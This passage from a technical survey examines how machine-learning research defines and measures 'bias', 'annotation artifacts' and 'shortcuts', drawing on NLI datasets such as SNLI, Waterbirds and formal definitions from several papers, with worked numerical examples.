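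Their paper had more than 1,400 citations within five years, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), but later surveys report similar confusion. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found two problems under one name. A model has Type I bias if it performs worse for some groups than for others, as when face recognition makes more errors on women. It has Type II bias if its predictions depend on an attribute *A*, such as sex:

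|*P*(*Ŷ* | *A* = *a*) − *P*(*Ŷ* | *A* = *a*′)| > 0

Here *Ŷ* is the prediction, and *a* and *a*′ are two values of the attribute. Li and colleagues found many papers that cite one type as their motivation and then address the other. The mismatch matters because the two types usually have different causes. Type I often comes from having too few training examples of a group, and Type II from a correlation between the attribute and the label.

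They intend Type II to cover the backgrounds of photographs as well as protected attributes like sex. But the formula doesn't quite measure whether the model uses the attribute. In the cow and camel photographs, the shape rule ignores the background, yet it answers "cow" on 82% of the grass images and 18% of the sand images because most of the animals on grass are cows. By the formula, it has a large Type II bias. A perfect classifier would have an even larger one, since it would answer "cow" on 90% of the grass images and 10% of the sand images.

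In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger sample, the abstracts of 6,520 articles that mention bias. They used software to sort the abstracts into 18 topics, which they grouped under four themes: algorithms, applications, data, and social and ethical questions. Some of the articles treat bias as a statistical parameter to tune rather than a problem. Because the software groups articles by the words they share, the topics are better evidence of how widely uses of the term vary than of how carefully any author defines it.

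### What "debiasing" changes

Bias can be in the data, the training or the outputs, so "debiasing" can mean changing any of them, and these operations have little in common.

Some methods change the data. Torralba and Efros recommended adding negative examples from other datasets and collecting images from several search engines in several countries. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe AFLite, which repeatedly deletes the examples that a simple model predicts most easily. This removes easy cues, but it may also make the dataset less representative. If most cows stand on grass, a collection without those typical cows is worse by Torralba and Efros's standard.

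Others leave the data alone and change the training. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, trained on several datasets at once and gave each dataset *i* its own classifier, with weights

*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵥ + Δᵢ

where *w*ᵥ is common to all the datasets and Δᵢ absorbs the peculiarities of one. For a new dataset they dropped the Δ terms and used *w*ᵥ alone. This beat an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data in 24 of 25 comparisons, by 2.8% on average. Tommasi and colleagues later found that such methods didn't help when they used features from neural networks. A different kind of training method tries to strip information about gender or race from a network's internal representations, which addresses social bias and need not make the network any better on new datasets.

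Developers can also adjust a trained model's output without changing the model. Hellström and colleagues give the example of Google's image search. In 2018 only 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and a search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men. Google reportedly changed the algorithm to show more women. This may have reduced social bias, but it made the results less representative of actual chief executives, which increased bias in Torralba and Efros's sense of the word.

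Reducing social bias can increase inductive bias, which is a restriction on the functions a classifier can learn. Hellström and colleagues point out that requiring a classifier to make errors equally often for two groups rules out many of the functions it could otherwise have learned.

None of these operations guarantees a change in anyone's life. A bank might adopt a debiased model and then ignore its recommendations for the applicants the bank used to reject. Anyone who claims that debiasing reduced a social harm has to measure that harm. Blodgett and colleagues found that most of the papers that cited allocational harms did not measure them.

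### An accurate record of discrimination

Suppose a company keeps complete and accurate records of 1,000 job applicants, 500 men and 500 women. In each group, 250 are qualified. The managers hired 200 of the qualified men and 100 of the qualified women, and nobody else. Is this dataset biased?

The dataset accurately represents what the company did. It contains every applicant and every decision, so there is no selection bias, and the share of women hired (20%) is exactly the true share. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) summarizes a distinction by Danks and London between statistical, legal and moral bias, and notes that the three need not align. These records have no statistical bias, but the decisions they document are morally biased and in many countries illegal. Hellström and colleagues would call this historical bias, which can occur even in perfectly measured data. The definition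 of bias in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also fits, since a relevant variable (being hired) depends on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not.

The answer changes if someone uses the records to find out who is qualified. The label "hired" is then a poor measure of qualification. By that measure, 20% of women and 40% of men are qualified, when the true share is 50% for both. The dataset now has a statistical bias as well, although every entry is correct. Inductive bias and preferences for cues become relevant only when someone trains a model.

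Suppose somebody does, and the model reproduces every past decision. Measured against the records, it makes no errors for either group, so it has no Type I bias, but it has Type II bias because it selects 40% of men and 20% of women. Measured against actual qualifications, it also has Type I bias, since it misses 20% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. Hellström and colleagues warn about the comparison with the records, where a model can pass a test of equal error rates merely because the test treats biased decisions as correct.

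Deleting the applicants' sex from the records may not help, because details such as hobbies or a career break can indicate it. The company could instead change the labels, or weight the examples so that qualified women and men are hired at the same rate. This makes sense for a tool that will advise managers on future applicants. But a court measuring how badly the managers discriminated, or a researcher predicting what they will do next year, needs the original records, because the "debiased" version would be biased for that purpose.

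## Artifact: traces of how the data were made

In laboratory science, an artifact is an effect that comes from the procedure and not from the thing under study. Chemicals that preserve tissue for the microscope can shrink the cells and leave gaps between them, which an unaware observer might report as a feature of living tissue. The correlation of about 0.5 between Pearson's ratios of shuffled bones is also an artifact, because it comes from dividing both measurements by the same third measurement. Calling something an artifact is therefore a claim about its origin, and it implies that a different procedure, applied to the same material, would make the effect shrink or disappear. The phrase "annotation artifact" began with this meaning, but language researchers now often use it for any pattern that gives away a label, whatever the cause.

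### How the sentences gave away their labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The best-known dataset for the task is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read each caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Every premise therefore came with all three labels, so a model that saw only the premise would learn nothing about the answer. The hypotheses, however, could contain clues to the label, because workers wrote each one with a particular label in mind.

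The guidelines gave workers an example in which the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" had the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", the neutral hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch".

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, conjectured that the framing of this task shaped the language that workers chose, and they named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. To find them, they scored every word against every label by pointwise mutual information:

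PMI(word, class) = log[ *p*(word, class) / (*p*(word) *p*(class)) ]

This is the unnormalized form of the score that the cow and camel example used for animals and grass. With three equally common classes, it is the logarithm of the class's share of the word's occurrences divided by one third. A word that occurs only in contradictions gets the highest possible score, log 3 or about 1.10, even if it occurs just five times. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. The word that occurs five times then has counts of 105, 100 and 100, and its score falls to about 0.03. A word with 1,800 of its 2,000 occurrences in contradictions still scores about 0.91.

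The top words for entailment included "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which replace more specific words in the premise, such as "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses often had modifiers like "tall" and "sad", or gave a reason for what people were doing. Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since someone asleep can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral, and 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that some workers just deleted words from the caption.

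They then trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighboring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the "matched" test of MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from a wider range of sources, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4%. Some of these correct answers are luck. If the classifier could identify the label for some hypotheses and gave the rest the most common label, it would have to identify about half of the labels in SNLI and about 29% in MultiNLI to get these scores.

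The high accuracy establishes an association claim about the data. It also shows that a model could do well without the premise. Whether full NLI models ignore the premise is a separate question, which Gururangan and colleagues addressed by re-testing some of them on the harder examples. The evidence for the origin claim is more circumstantial. The guideline example contains "animals", "outdoors", a couch and a purpose clause, all of which resemble patterns in the data. But nobody in the study gave a second group of workers a different example to see whether the patterns changed, which is how a laboratory scientist would test the claim.

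Gururangan and colleagues emphasized that an artifact doesn't make any single example wrong. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. The problem is the mix of examples, and deleting the ones that contain the artifact can make it worse. If someone removes every contradiction with the word "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance such words across the labels.

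### Ten datasets and several origins

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets built in different ways. On six, their hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, the two had identical test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy for the six datasets where the model did better, except for MultiNLI, where it gives accuracy on the matched development set.

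| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 34.28% | 69.00% |
| MultiNLI | Same method, more varied premises | 35.45% | 55.52% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 65.44% | 86.57% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, reworded as statements | 60.04% | 66.56% |
| JOCI | Software generated them and people rated how likely they were | 57.26% | 62.61% |
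| FN+ | Software replaced a word of the premise | 57.48% | 61.11% |

A hypothesis can reveal its label in ways other than through workers' habits. Poliak and colleagues looked at why the model succeeded on two of the last four datasets, where those habits could not have helped it. In FN+, the software often made a sentence ungrammatical when it inserted a word with the wrong meaning, as in "That is the way the system creations". They checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the model correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. So the model could do better than chance by noticing bad grammar. The bad grammar is an artifact in the laboratory sense, although it comes from software and not from an annotator.

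In SPR, by contrast, the hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a model can guess that the first is true and the second false because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues thought this seemed a different category of dataset bias, and not strictly wrong as language understanding. The pattern comes from the world, so a new dataset made from the same templates and other texts would show it too. A hypothesis-only test can therefore show that the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, but not whether the cause is workers' habits, bad grammar or ordinary knowledge.

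Dataset builders now routinely run the hypothesis-only test, but a model's failure to beat chance doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested two large language models on the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell to between 21% and 29%. The paper compares this with 33.3% for random guessing and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts. But a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever it has no premise would score about 17% if the three classes are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, so the low scores may reflect caution. A low score would be more reassuring from a classifier trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses, as in the 2018 studies, because a model has to see labeled examples to learn the patterns of one dataset.

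### Several names for one finding

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) list earlier papers' names for the finding that a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues called it "annotation artifacts", Poliak and colleagues "statistical irregularities", and Feng and colleagues (2019) "partial-input heuristics". Liu and colleagues chose "hypothesis-only bias".

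These names have different implications. "Annotation artifacts" places the pattern in the data and attributes it to annotation. "Statistical irregularities" also places it in the data but gives no cause, which suits Poliak and colleagues' mixed findings. "Partial-input heuristics" could describe either a worker's habits or a classifier's rule, since both people and models use heuristics. "Hypothesis-only bias" could refer to the dataset or to a model trained on it, though Liu and colleagues say they think the bias comes from human annotation. They found that 85.2% of hypotheses with the phrase "video games" were contradictions, and that a classifier restricted to such phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, nearly as well as fastText.

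Later papers mix the names more freely. Within a few sentences, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses "artifacts" to sort "spurious correlations" into three "heuristics used by annotators", then calls the link between negation and contradiction a "bias". The title of *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) places the problem in the dataset, but the method leaves the dataset unchanged and gives artifact-heavy examples less weight during training. The text more accurately describes the outcome as a reduction in "artifact reliance", which is a property of the model.

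### Any skew as an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define "artifact" statistically, without reference to annotators. They assume that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the label. The word "amazing" is more common in favorable film reviews, but it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences, so a competent reader judges the whole review. They therefore regard all correlations between single words and labels as spurious, and call a task without any such correlations a competency problem. A word has an artifact if the distribution of labels among the examples that contain it differs from uniform by a statistically significant amount.

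Human bias still enters their account, as a model of how the skew arises. Suppose a word would occur equally often with a positive and a negative label, and a writer discards a fraction *r* of the negative examples that contain it, replacing each with a new random example. For every positive example with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the positive share is

*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, this is about 67%. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way will not remove the skew. (The paper's formula for the variance of the measured share has a stray square. It should be (1 − *r*) / [(2 − *r*)²*n*], but the significance test doesn't depend on it.)

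To test a word, they compute

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences in one class, and *p*₀ is the share that a uniform distribution would give, which is one third for SNLI. This is the standard test for a proportion. For a single word, a one-sided test at the 1% level would flag any *z* above 2.33. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and at that level about 280 of them would be flagged by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the threshold to about 4.96.

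Two imaginary words show how the test treats common and rare ones.

| Occurrences | Share in one class | *z* | PMI | Share at the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 4.95 | 0.30 | 45.02% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 4.47 | 0.02 | 34.07% |

Both words are clearly artifacts without the correction but fall just short of the threshold with it. The first would cross it with one more occurrence in the same class, and the second with about 110 more. The first word is more useful to a model, though. Guessing that class whenever the word appears would be right 45% of the time, compared with 34% for the second word, which is barely better than chance. The test measures how certain a deviation from one third is, whereas PMI measures its size. Because *z* grows with the square root of *n*, any deviation, however small, will cross the threshold in a large enough sample. A word with a million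 occurrences would cross the corrected threshold at 33.57%.

Gardner and colleagues regard this as an advantage over PMI, which misses common words with slight skews. To show that such words matter, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest *z* for each SNLI class, and gave a trained model one word at a time as its entire premise or hypothesis. The model's average probability for the class was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural. The high-scoring group also probably contains some strongly skewed words, so the averages don't isolate the effect of a skew of one percentage point.

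Under this definition, the number of artifacts depends partly on the size of the dataset, whereas the word used to refer to how the data were made. Gardner and colleagues noticed that a random 24% of SNLI's training data had far fewer artifacts than the full set, although the same workers had written the sentences under the same instructions, because the test has less power on a smaller sample. They also exempted some skews by hand. In a study of sentences where a phrase could attach to either the verb or the noun, phrases beginning with "of" almost always attached to the noun when the verb was "have". They said this was not an artifact because English grammar nearly requires it. The exception is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English rather than on the test.

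### Eisenstein's counterexamples

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares this definition with a causal one, under which a feature is suspect if changing it would leave the label the same. In his example, each restaurant review has a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza / was / delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

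Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any review would not change the sentiment. This is a spurious correlation in the older statistical sense, since it comes from reviewers' tastes, and it may well reverse in a city with better sushi. "Pizza" is therefore a problem under both definitions.

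They disagree about negation. Suppose equal numbers of reviews say that the food "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". The first two groups are positive and the last two negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the sentiment and Gardner and colleagues' test would find nothing. Yet swapping "was" for "wasn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", reverses the label. A feature can therefore be essential to the answer without being correlated with it.

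The perfect balance in this example is also unrealistic. People who enjoy a meal usually say that it was delicious, and rarely that it wasn't disappointing. If 90% of both positive and negative reviews avoid negation, then 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. This skew arises without any mistake by annotators, so Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such skews too narrowly to annotators' bias and priming. He argues that nearly every word will correlate with the label to some extent in anything larger than a toy example. He recommends concentrating on features that correlate with the label even though a plausible causal model implies that changing them would not affect it. Building even a partial causal model takes knowledge of the language and the task, and he concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without that knowledge.

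Eisenstein is right that a correlation alone can't identify the features worth removing. But his recommendation would leave out the most famous annotation artifact, the link between "not" and contradiction. Inserting "not" into a hypothesis usually changes whether the premise entails it, so NLI labels are not invariant to negation. He acknowledges a version of this problem. Neither definition separates the negated verb from the adjective in his reviews, and he writes that singling out negation would need some further justification. For SNLI, the origin claim provides one. Negation is part of the meaning of a hypothesis, but how often it appears in contradictions depends on what the workers chose to write.

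### Objects in photographs

Image researchers often use "artifact" for something visible in an image. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe the band-aids, rulers and skin markings in a collection of skin photographs as data artifacts. For a controlled experiment, they also printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images. Watermarks are artifacts in the same sense, and heatmaps have sometimes shown that a classifier based its decision on one.

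These objects have some connection with the laboratory meaning, since a ruler or a timestamp is there because of how somebody took the picture. But "artifact" now refers to the object, not to its relationship with the label. If a clinic laid a ruler beside every lesion, benign or malignant, each photograph would contain an artifact in the visual sense but not in Gardner and colleagues' sense, because the ruler wouldn't predict the label. An SNLI hypothesis with the word "sleeping" is the opposite case, as it contains nothing foreign and the problem appears only in how often the word occurs with each label.

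*Navigating Neural Space* distinguishes an artifact from a shortcut, which it defines as a prediction strategy based on an unintended correlation between labels and artifacts. The timestamps show why this distinction is useful. If a timestamp appears only in melanoma images, it is a sure sign of melanoma, but learning to look for it would help a model classify at most 1% of the melanoma images. We know the artifact is present because the experimenters inserted it, but finding out whether a given network has learned the shortcut requires a separate test. The 2025 melanoma paper by Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues is less careful about the distinction and calls the ruler an artifact, a bias and a shortcut.

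### When a language model writes the hypotheses

Researchers first attributed annotation artifacts to crowd workers' habit of writing quickly. Now they often have language models write the sentences instead, which raises the question of whether the term still applies. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave several language models almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received and asked for hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They checked 300 examples from each model by hand and dropped one model, PaLM 2, because they disagreed with too many of its labels. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on the remaining models' data, one that counts single words (Naive Bayes) and one based on the neural network BERT.

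| Author of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Word-counting classifier | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70b | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses also revealed the most about their labels. Checking labels one at a time therefore won't find the problem, as Gururangan and colleagues' point about individual examples suggests. The models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than people's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, or over a fifth of them if a third of the 133,629 training pairs are contradictions. A classifier that used only the ten most informative words was more than 60% accurate on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it was barely more accurate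 than always guessing the most common label.

Some of the give-away words came from the instructions. "There", which opens the guideline's entailed hypothesis, was a sign of entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's sentences, and "catch", from the example about the puppies and the stick, was a sign of a neutral hypothesis in Llama's. Gururangan and colleagues had the same kind of evidence for the crowd workers, and the wording of the task seems to have affected the models and the workers in a similar way.

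The model probably repeats itself for a different reason than workers, who may reuse a formula to save time. The researchers sent it each premise separately, so it had no record of its earlier answers and couldn't have followed SNLI's instruction to workers not to reuse the same sentence. If this is the cause, the artifact comes from how the researchers called the model, and showing it its previous answers should reduce the repetition.

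Crowd workers may also be an indirect source of artifacts. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, well above its 72% on SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to have a stronger form of the workers' habits. It might have learned them from human writing, perhaps including SNLI, or the shared instructions might produce the same habits in any writer. GPT-4's hypotheses have few words in common with SNLI's for the same premises and labels, so copying is unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have imitated them. Varying the instructions would help separate these explanations, but the study used only one prompt.

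Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, extended the study to social stereotypes, such as an association between women and baking in GPT-4's hypotheses. The word "Biases" in the new title covers both artifacts and stereotypes, although only the artifacts have to do with labels. They caution that it is unclear how much these patterns harm models trained on the data, since earlier work found that NLI models generally take the premise into account.

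The most recent work on this problem drops the claim that an artifact comes from how the data were made. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audit benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. They use only six surface features of the answer, including its length and the number of negations, and delete the worst pairs until these features barely predict which answer is correct. They write that one advantage of the method is that nobody has to work out how the dataset was created. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the six features identified the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, mostly because of negation. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the questions are about popular misconceptions, so "No" is often the right reply. They still call the pattern an artifact, and their cleaned version has 476 of the original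 790 pairs.

They also audited MedHallu, a medical benchmark in which a language model wrote the incorrect answers and the correct ones came from an existing dataset. The classifier had an AUC of 0.821, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Length alone gave 0.710. Since the correct and incorrect answers have different authors, the classifier may partly be detecting the model's style. In that case the pattern is an artifact in the laboratory sense, and having the same author write both answers might remove it without deleting any questions.

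## Shortcut: a feature, a decision rule or both

Later papers usually start from the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, who describe shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as the real world. A shortcut in this sense requires a model, or at least a rule that a model could carry out, whereas a dataset can contain artifacts even if nobody ever trains a model on it. But Geirhos and colleagues also apply the word to features of the data, and other researchers have taken up both uses.

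### Four nested classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues start with every possible decision rule and narrow the set in three steps. They illustrate the steps with their toy problem, in which position, the number of white pixels and shape all distinguish the stars from the moons in the training images.

- All possible decision rules. Many of them solve nothing. One answers "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel, and since moons have white pixels too, it always answers "star".
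- Rules that solve the training data. Some of these only overfit, which means that they work on the training images but not on new images from the same distribution. A list of every training image with its label would be an extreme case.
- Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Position, white pixels and shape all do.
- The intended solution, which also passes o.o.d. tests. Here, most people would choose shape.

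Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail an o.o.d. test. This definition excludes overfitted rules, which fail the i.i.d. test, but it can include rules learned by animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to have learned to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, although rats see color poorly. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

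The phrase "fail to transfer" doesn't specify which test a rule must fail or how badly. If someone randomizes the positions of the stars and moons, the position rule drops to chance, but counting white pixels still works perfectly because the stars are still larger. If someone randomizes the sizes instead, pixel counting fails and the position rule still works. So pixel counting turns out to be a shortcut only if someone thinks to vary the size. Geirhos and colleagues recommend o.o.d. tests on which most current models struggle, and they expect the tests to change as models improve. A rule could therefore pass every test that exists today and turn out to be a shortcut next year. The network trained on stars and moons fell to chance, whereas the pneumonia classifier merely did surprisingly badly at new hospitals, but Geirhos and colleagues count both as shortcut learning.

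They also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. The definition therefore combines a claim about transfer with a claim about what somebody intended, and one can be true without the other. For example, a classifier might detect a disease from a sign in the scan that no doctor knew about, and this rule might transfer to every hospital even though nobody intended it. Such a rule doesn't clearly fit any of the four classes, because the only rules that pass the o.o.d. tests there are the intended ones. Geirhos and colleagues recognize that imitating people isn't always the goal, and mention medicine as a field where developers may want to improve on human performance.

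### Shortcut features and shortcut opportunities

Geirhos and colleagues define a "shortcut feature" as one that helps a model on i.i.d. data but fails in o.o.d. tests. A few paragraphs later, they write of "shortcut opportunities (or shortcut features) in the data", meaning possibilities for solving a problem differently than intended. So the term can refer to a cue that a model has used or to one that some model could use.

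Their own example shows why the difference matters. The network that learned position was fully connected, so it had separate connections for every pixel. They note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The opportunity is in the images regardless of the network, but only the fully connected network can use it.

They argue that whether a model takes a shortcut opportunity depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimization method. For example, the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They use ease of learning to explain why networks learn shortcuts, but their definition doesn't include it, so a shortcut could in principle be harder to learn than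 the intended solution.

Because "shortcut" can mean a feature or a decision rule, a reader who sees only the phrase "we found a shortcut" can't tell whether the researchers have evidence about a dataset or about a trained model. The cow and camel photographs can contain a shortcut even if nobody has trained a model on them, but showing that a model uses a shortcut requires evidence about that model.

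### Waterbirds: a correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using different words for the data and the model. They call a correlation between a feature and the target spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut occurs when a model relies on such a correlation.

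They base their definition on that of Geirhos and colleagues, which they paraphrase as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. This paraphrase leaves out the i.i.d. test and the failure to transfer, so a rule that merely overfits would qualify. Their own definition doesn't require failure to transfer either, so it counts a model that relies on the scenery as having a shortcut even if the model never encounters an animal in an unusual place.

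Their running example is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test images, 50% do.

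The correlation between bird and background is world-induced, since waterbirds spend more time near water. If a photographer had signed all the pictures of waterbirds and none of those of landbirds, the correlation between signature and label would be sampling-induced.

The dataset belongs partly to both categories. The direction of the correlation comes from nature, but Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure and released scripts that let users select other backgrounds or group sizes. Steinmann and colleagues list such research datasets as deliberate cases of sampling-induced correlation, alongside data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a misleading cue. A high error rate on Waterbirds is therefore evidence of how models behave when the correlation is that strong, but it does not show how often they would misclassify photographs of birds in the wild.

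If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, relying on the background would no longer be a shortcut. A picture of a pelican pasted into a bamboo forest would change its label from "waterbird" to "land", and a classifier that uses only the background would now get it right instead of wrong. The bird would become the misleading cue. The type of bird matches the habitat in 95% of the training images, so a network could learn to use the bird as a shortcut to the habitat. Under this definition, a model has a shortcut only relative to a task.

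### Two formal definitions from 2026

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut feature relative to both another feature and a model. They consider tasks with two classes, and each feature also has two possible values. A "core feature" divides the inputs exactly as the correct labels do. To compare feature 1 with feature 2, they look at pairs of inputs on which the two features conflict. Let Ω₁ be the pairs that differ in feature 1 but not in feature 2, and Ω₂ the pairs that differ in feature 2 but not in feature 1. For *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, they calculate

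*S*ₖ(*f*) = E[ δ(*f*(*X*ᵢ), *f*(*X*ⱼ)) − δ(*Y*(*X*ᵢ), *Y*(*X*ⱼ)) | (*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) in Ωₖ ]

where *f* is the model's answer, *Y* is the correct label, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they are not. Feature 1 is a shortcut feature relative to feature 2 if *S*₁(*f*) < *S*₂(*f*). The "shortcut bias" is half the difference, (*S*₂ − *S*₁)/2.

In the cow and camel example, let feature 1 be the background and feature 2 the species, which is the core feature. Ω₁ contains pairs of images that show the same species on different backgrounds. The model should give both images the same answer, and *S*₁ falls from 0 toward −1 as it fails to do so more often. Ω₂ contains pairs of images that show a cow and a camel on the same background. The model should give them different answers, and *S*₂ rises from 0 toward 1 as it fails to do so more often. The shortcut bias is the average of these two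 error rates.

Rule B uses only the background, so both of its error rates are 100% and its bias is 1. Rule M, which uses the background when the shape is unclear, makes each kind of error on 20% of the pairs, so its bias is 0.20. Rule S never uses the background, but it guesses on unclear images and is wrong on 10% of all images wherever the animal stands. The probability that it gets exactly one image of a pair wrong is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, so its bias is 0.18. By this definition, the background is a shortcut feature for rule S even though S ignores it, with a bias almost as large as rule M's.

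This happens because the comparison is with a core feature, so *S*₁ can't be above 0 and *S*₂ can't be below 0. Any error on these pairs then makes the other feature a shortcut. Whether a photograph's file number is odd or even would also have a bias of about 0.18 for rule S. Li, Gai and Zhang prove a similar result, that if a core feature exists and a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then some feature is a shortcut for that model. Their proof uses the model's own answers as the feature. It gives *S*₂ for this feature as 0, whereas their formula gives 1, but the conclusion holds either way. They take the theorem to mean that existing models almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning. A more modest reading is that, under their definition, every imperfect model's errors count as the result of some shortcut.

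Comparing the background with an irrelevant feature, such as the file number, makes the measure more informative. The file number's bias is about 0.18 for rules B and S, and about 0.04 for rule M. The background's bias is well above the file number's for B and M, which use the background, and no higher for S, which doesn't.

Li, Gai and Zhang write that a shortcut should be both easy to learn and incorrect, but their formula doesn't measure ease. They study ease separately, with images of handwritten digits in red or green. The label records whether the digit is below 5, and 90% of the images in each class have that class's usual color. They trained one network on all the images at once and another on batches of 128. Examples separated mainly by color inside the first network and mainly by digit inside the second, which suggests that the same data can lead to different degrees of reliance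 on color. The accuracies on an i.i.d. test, 97.10% for the first network and 98.06% for the second, are weaker evidence of this. Color alone would be right about 90% of the time on that test, so neither network can have used only color.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define shortcuts by comparing training with deployment. They divide the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, which must satisfy one condition in each setting. They state these conditions using conditional independence, and the conditions are equivalent to the following, where *y* is the quantity to predict.

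- In training, *P*(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *c*) for at least some inputs.
- In deployment, *P*(*y* | *c*, *s*) = *P*(*y* | *c*).

In training, the spurious part provides information that the core part lacks, but in deployment it provides none. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on the spurious part.

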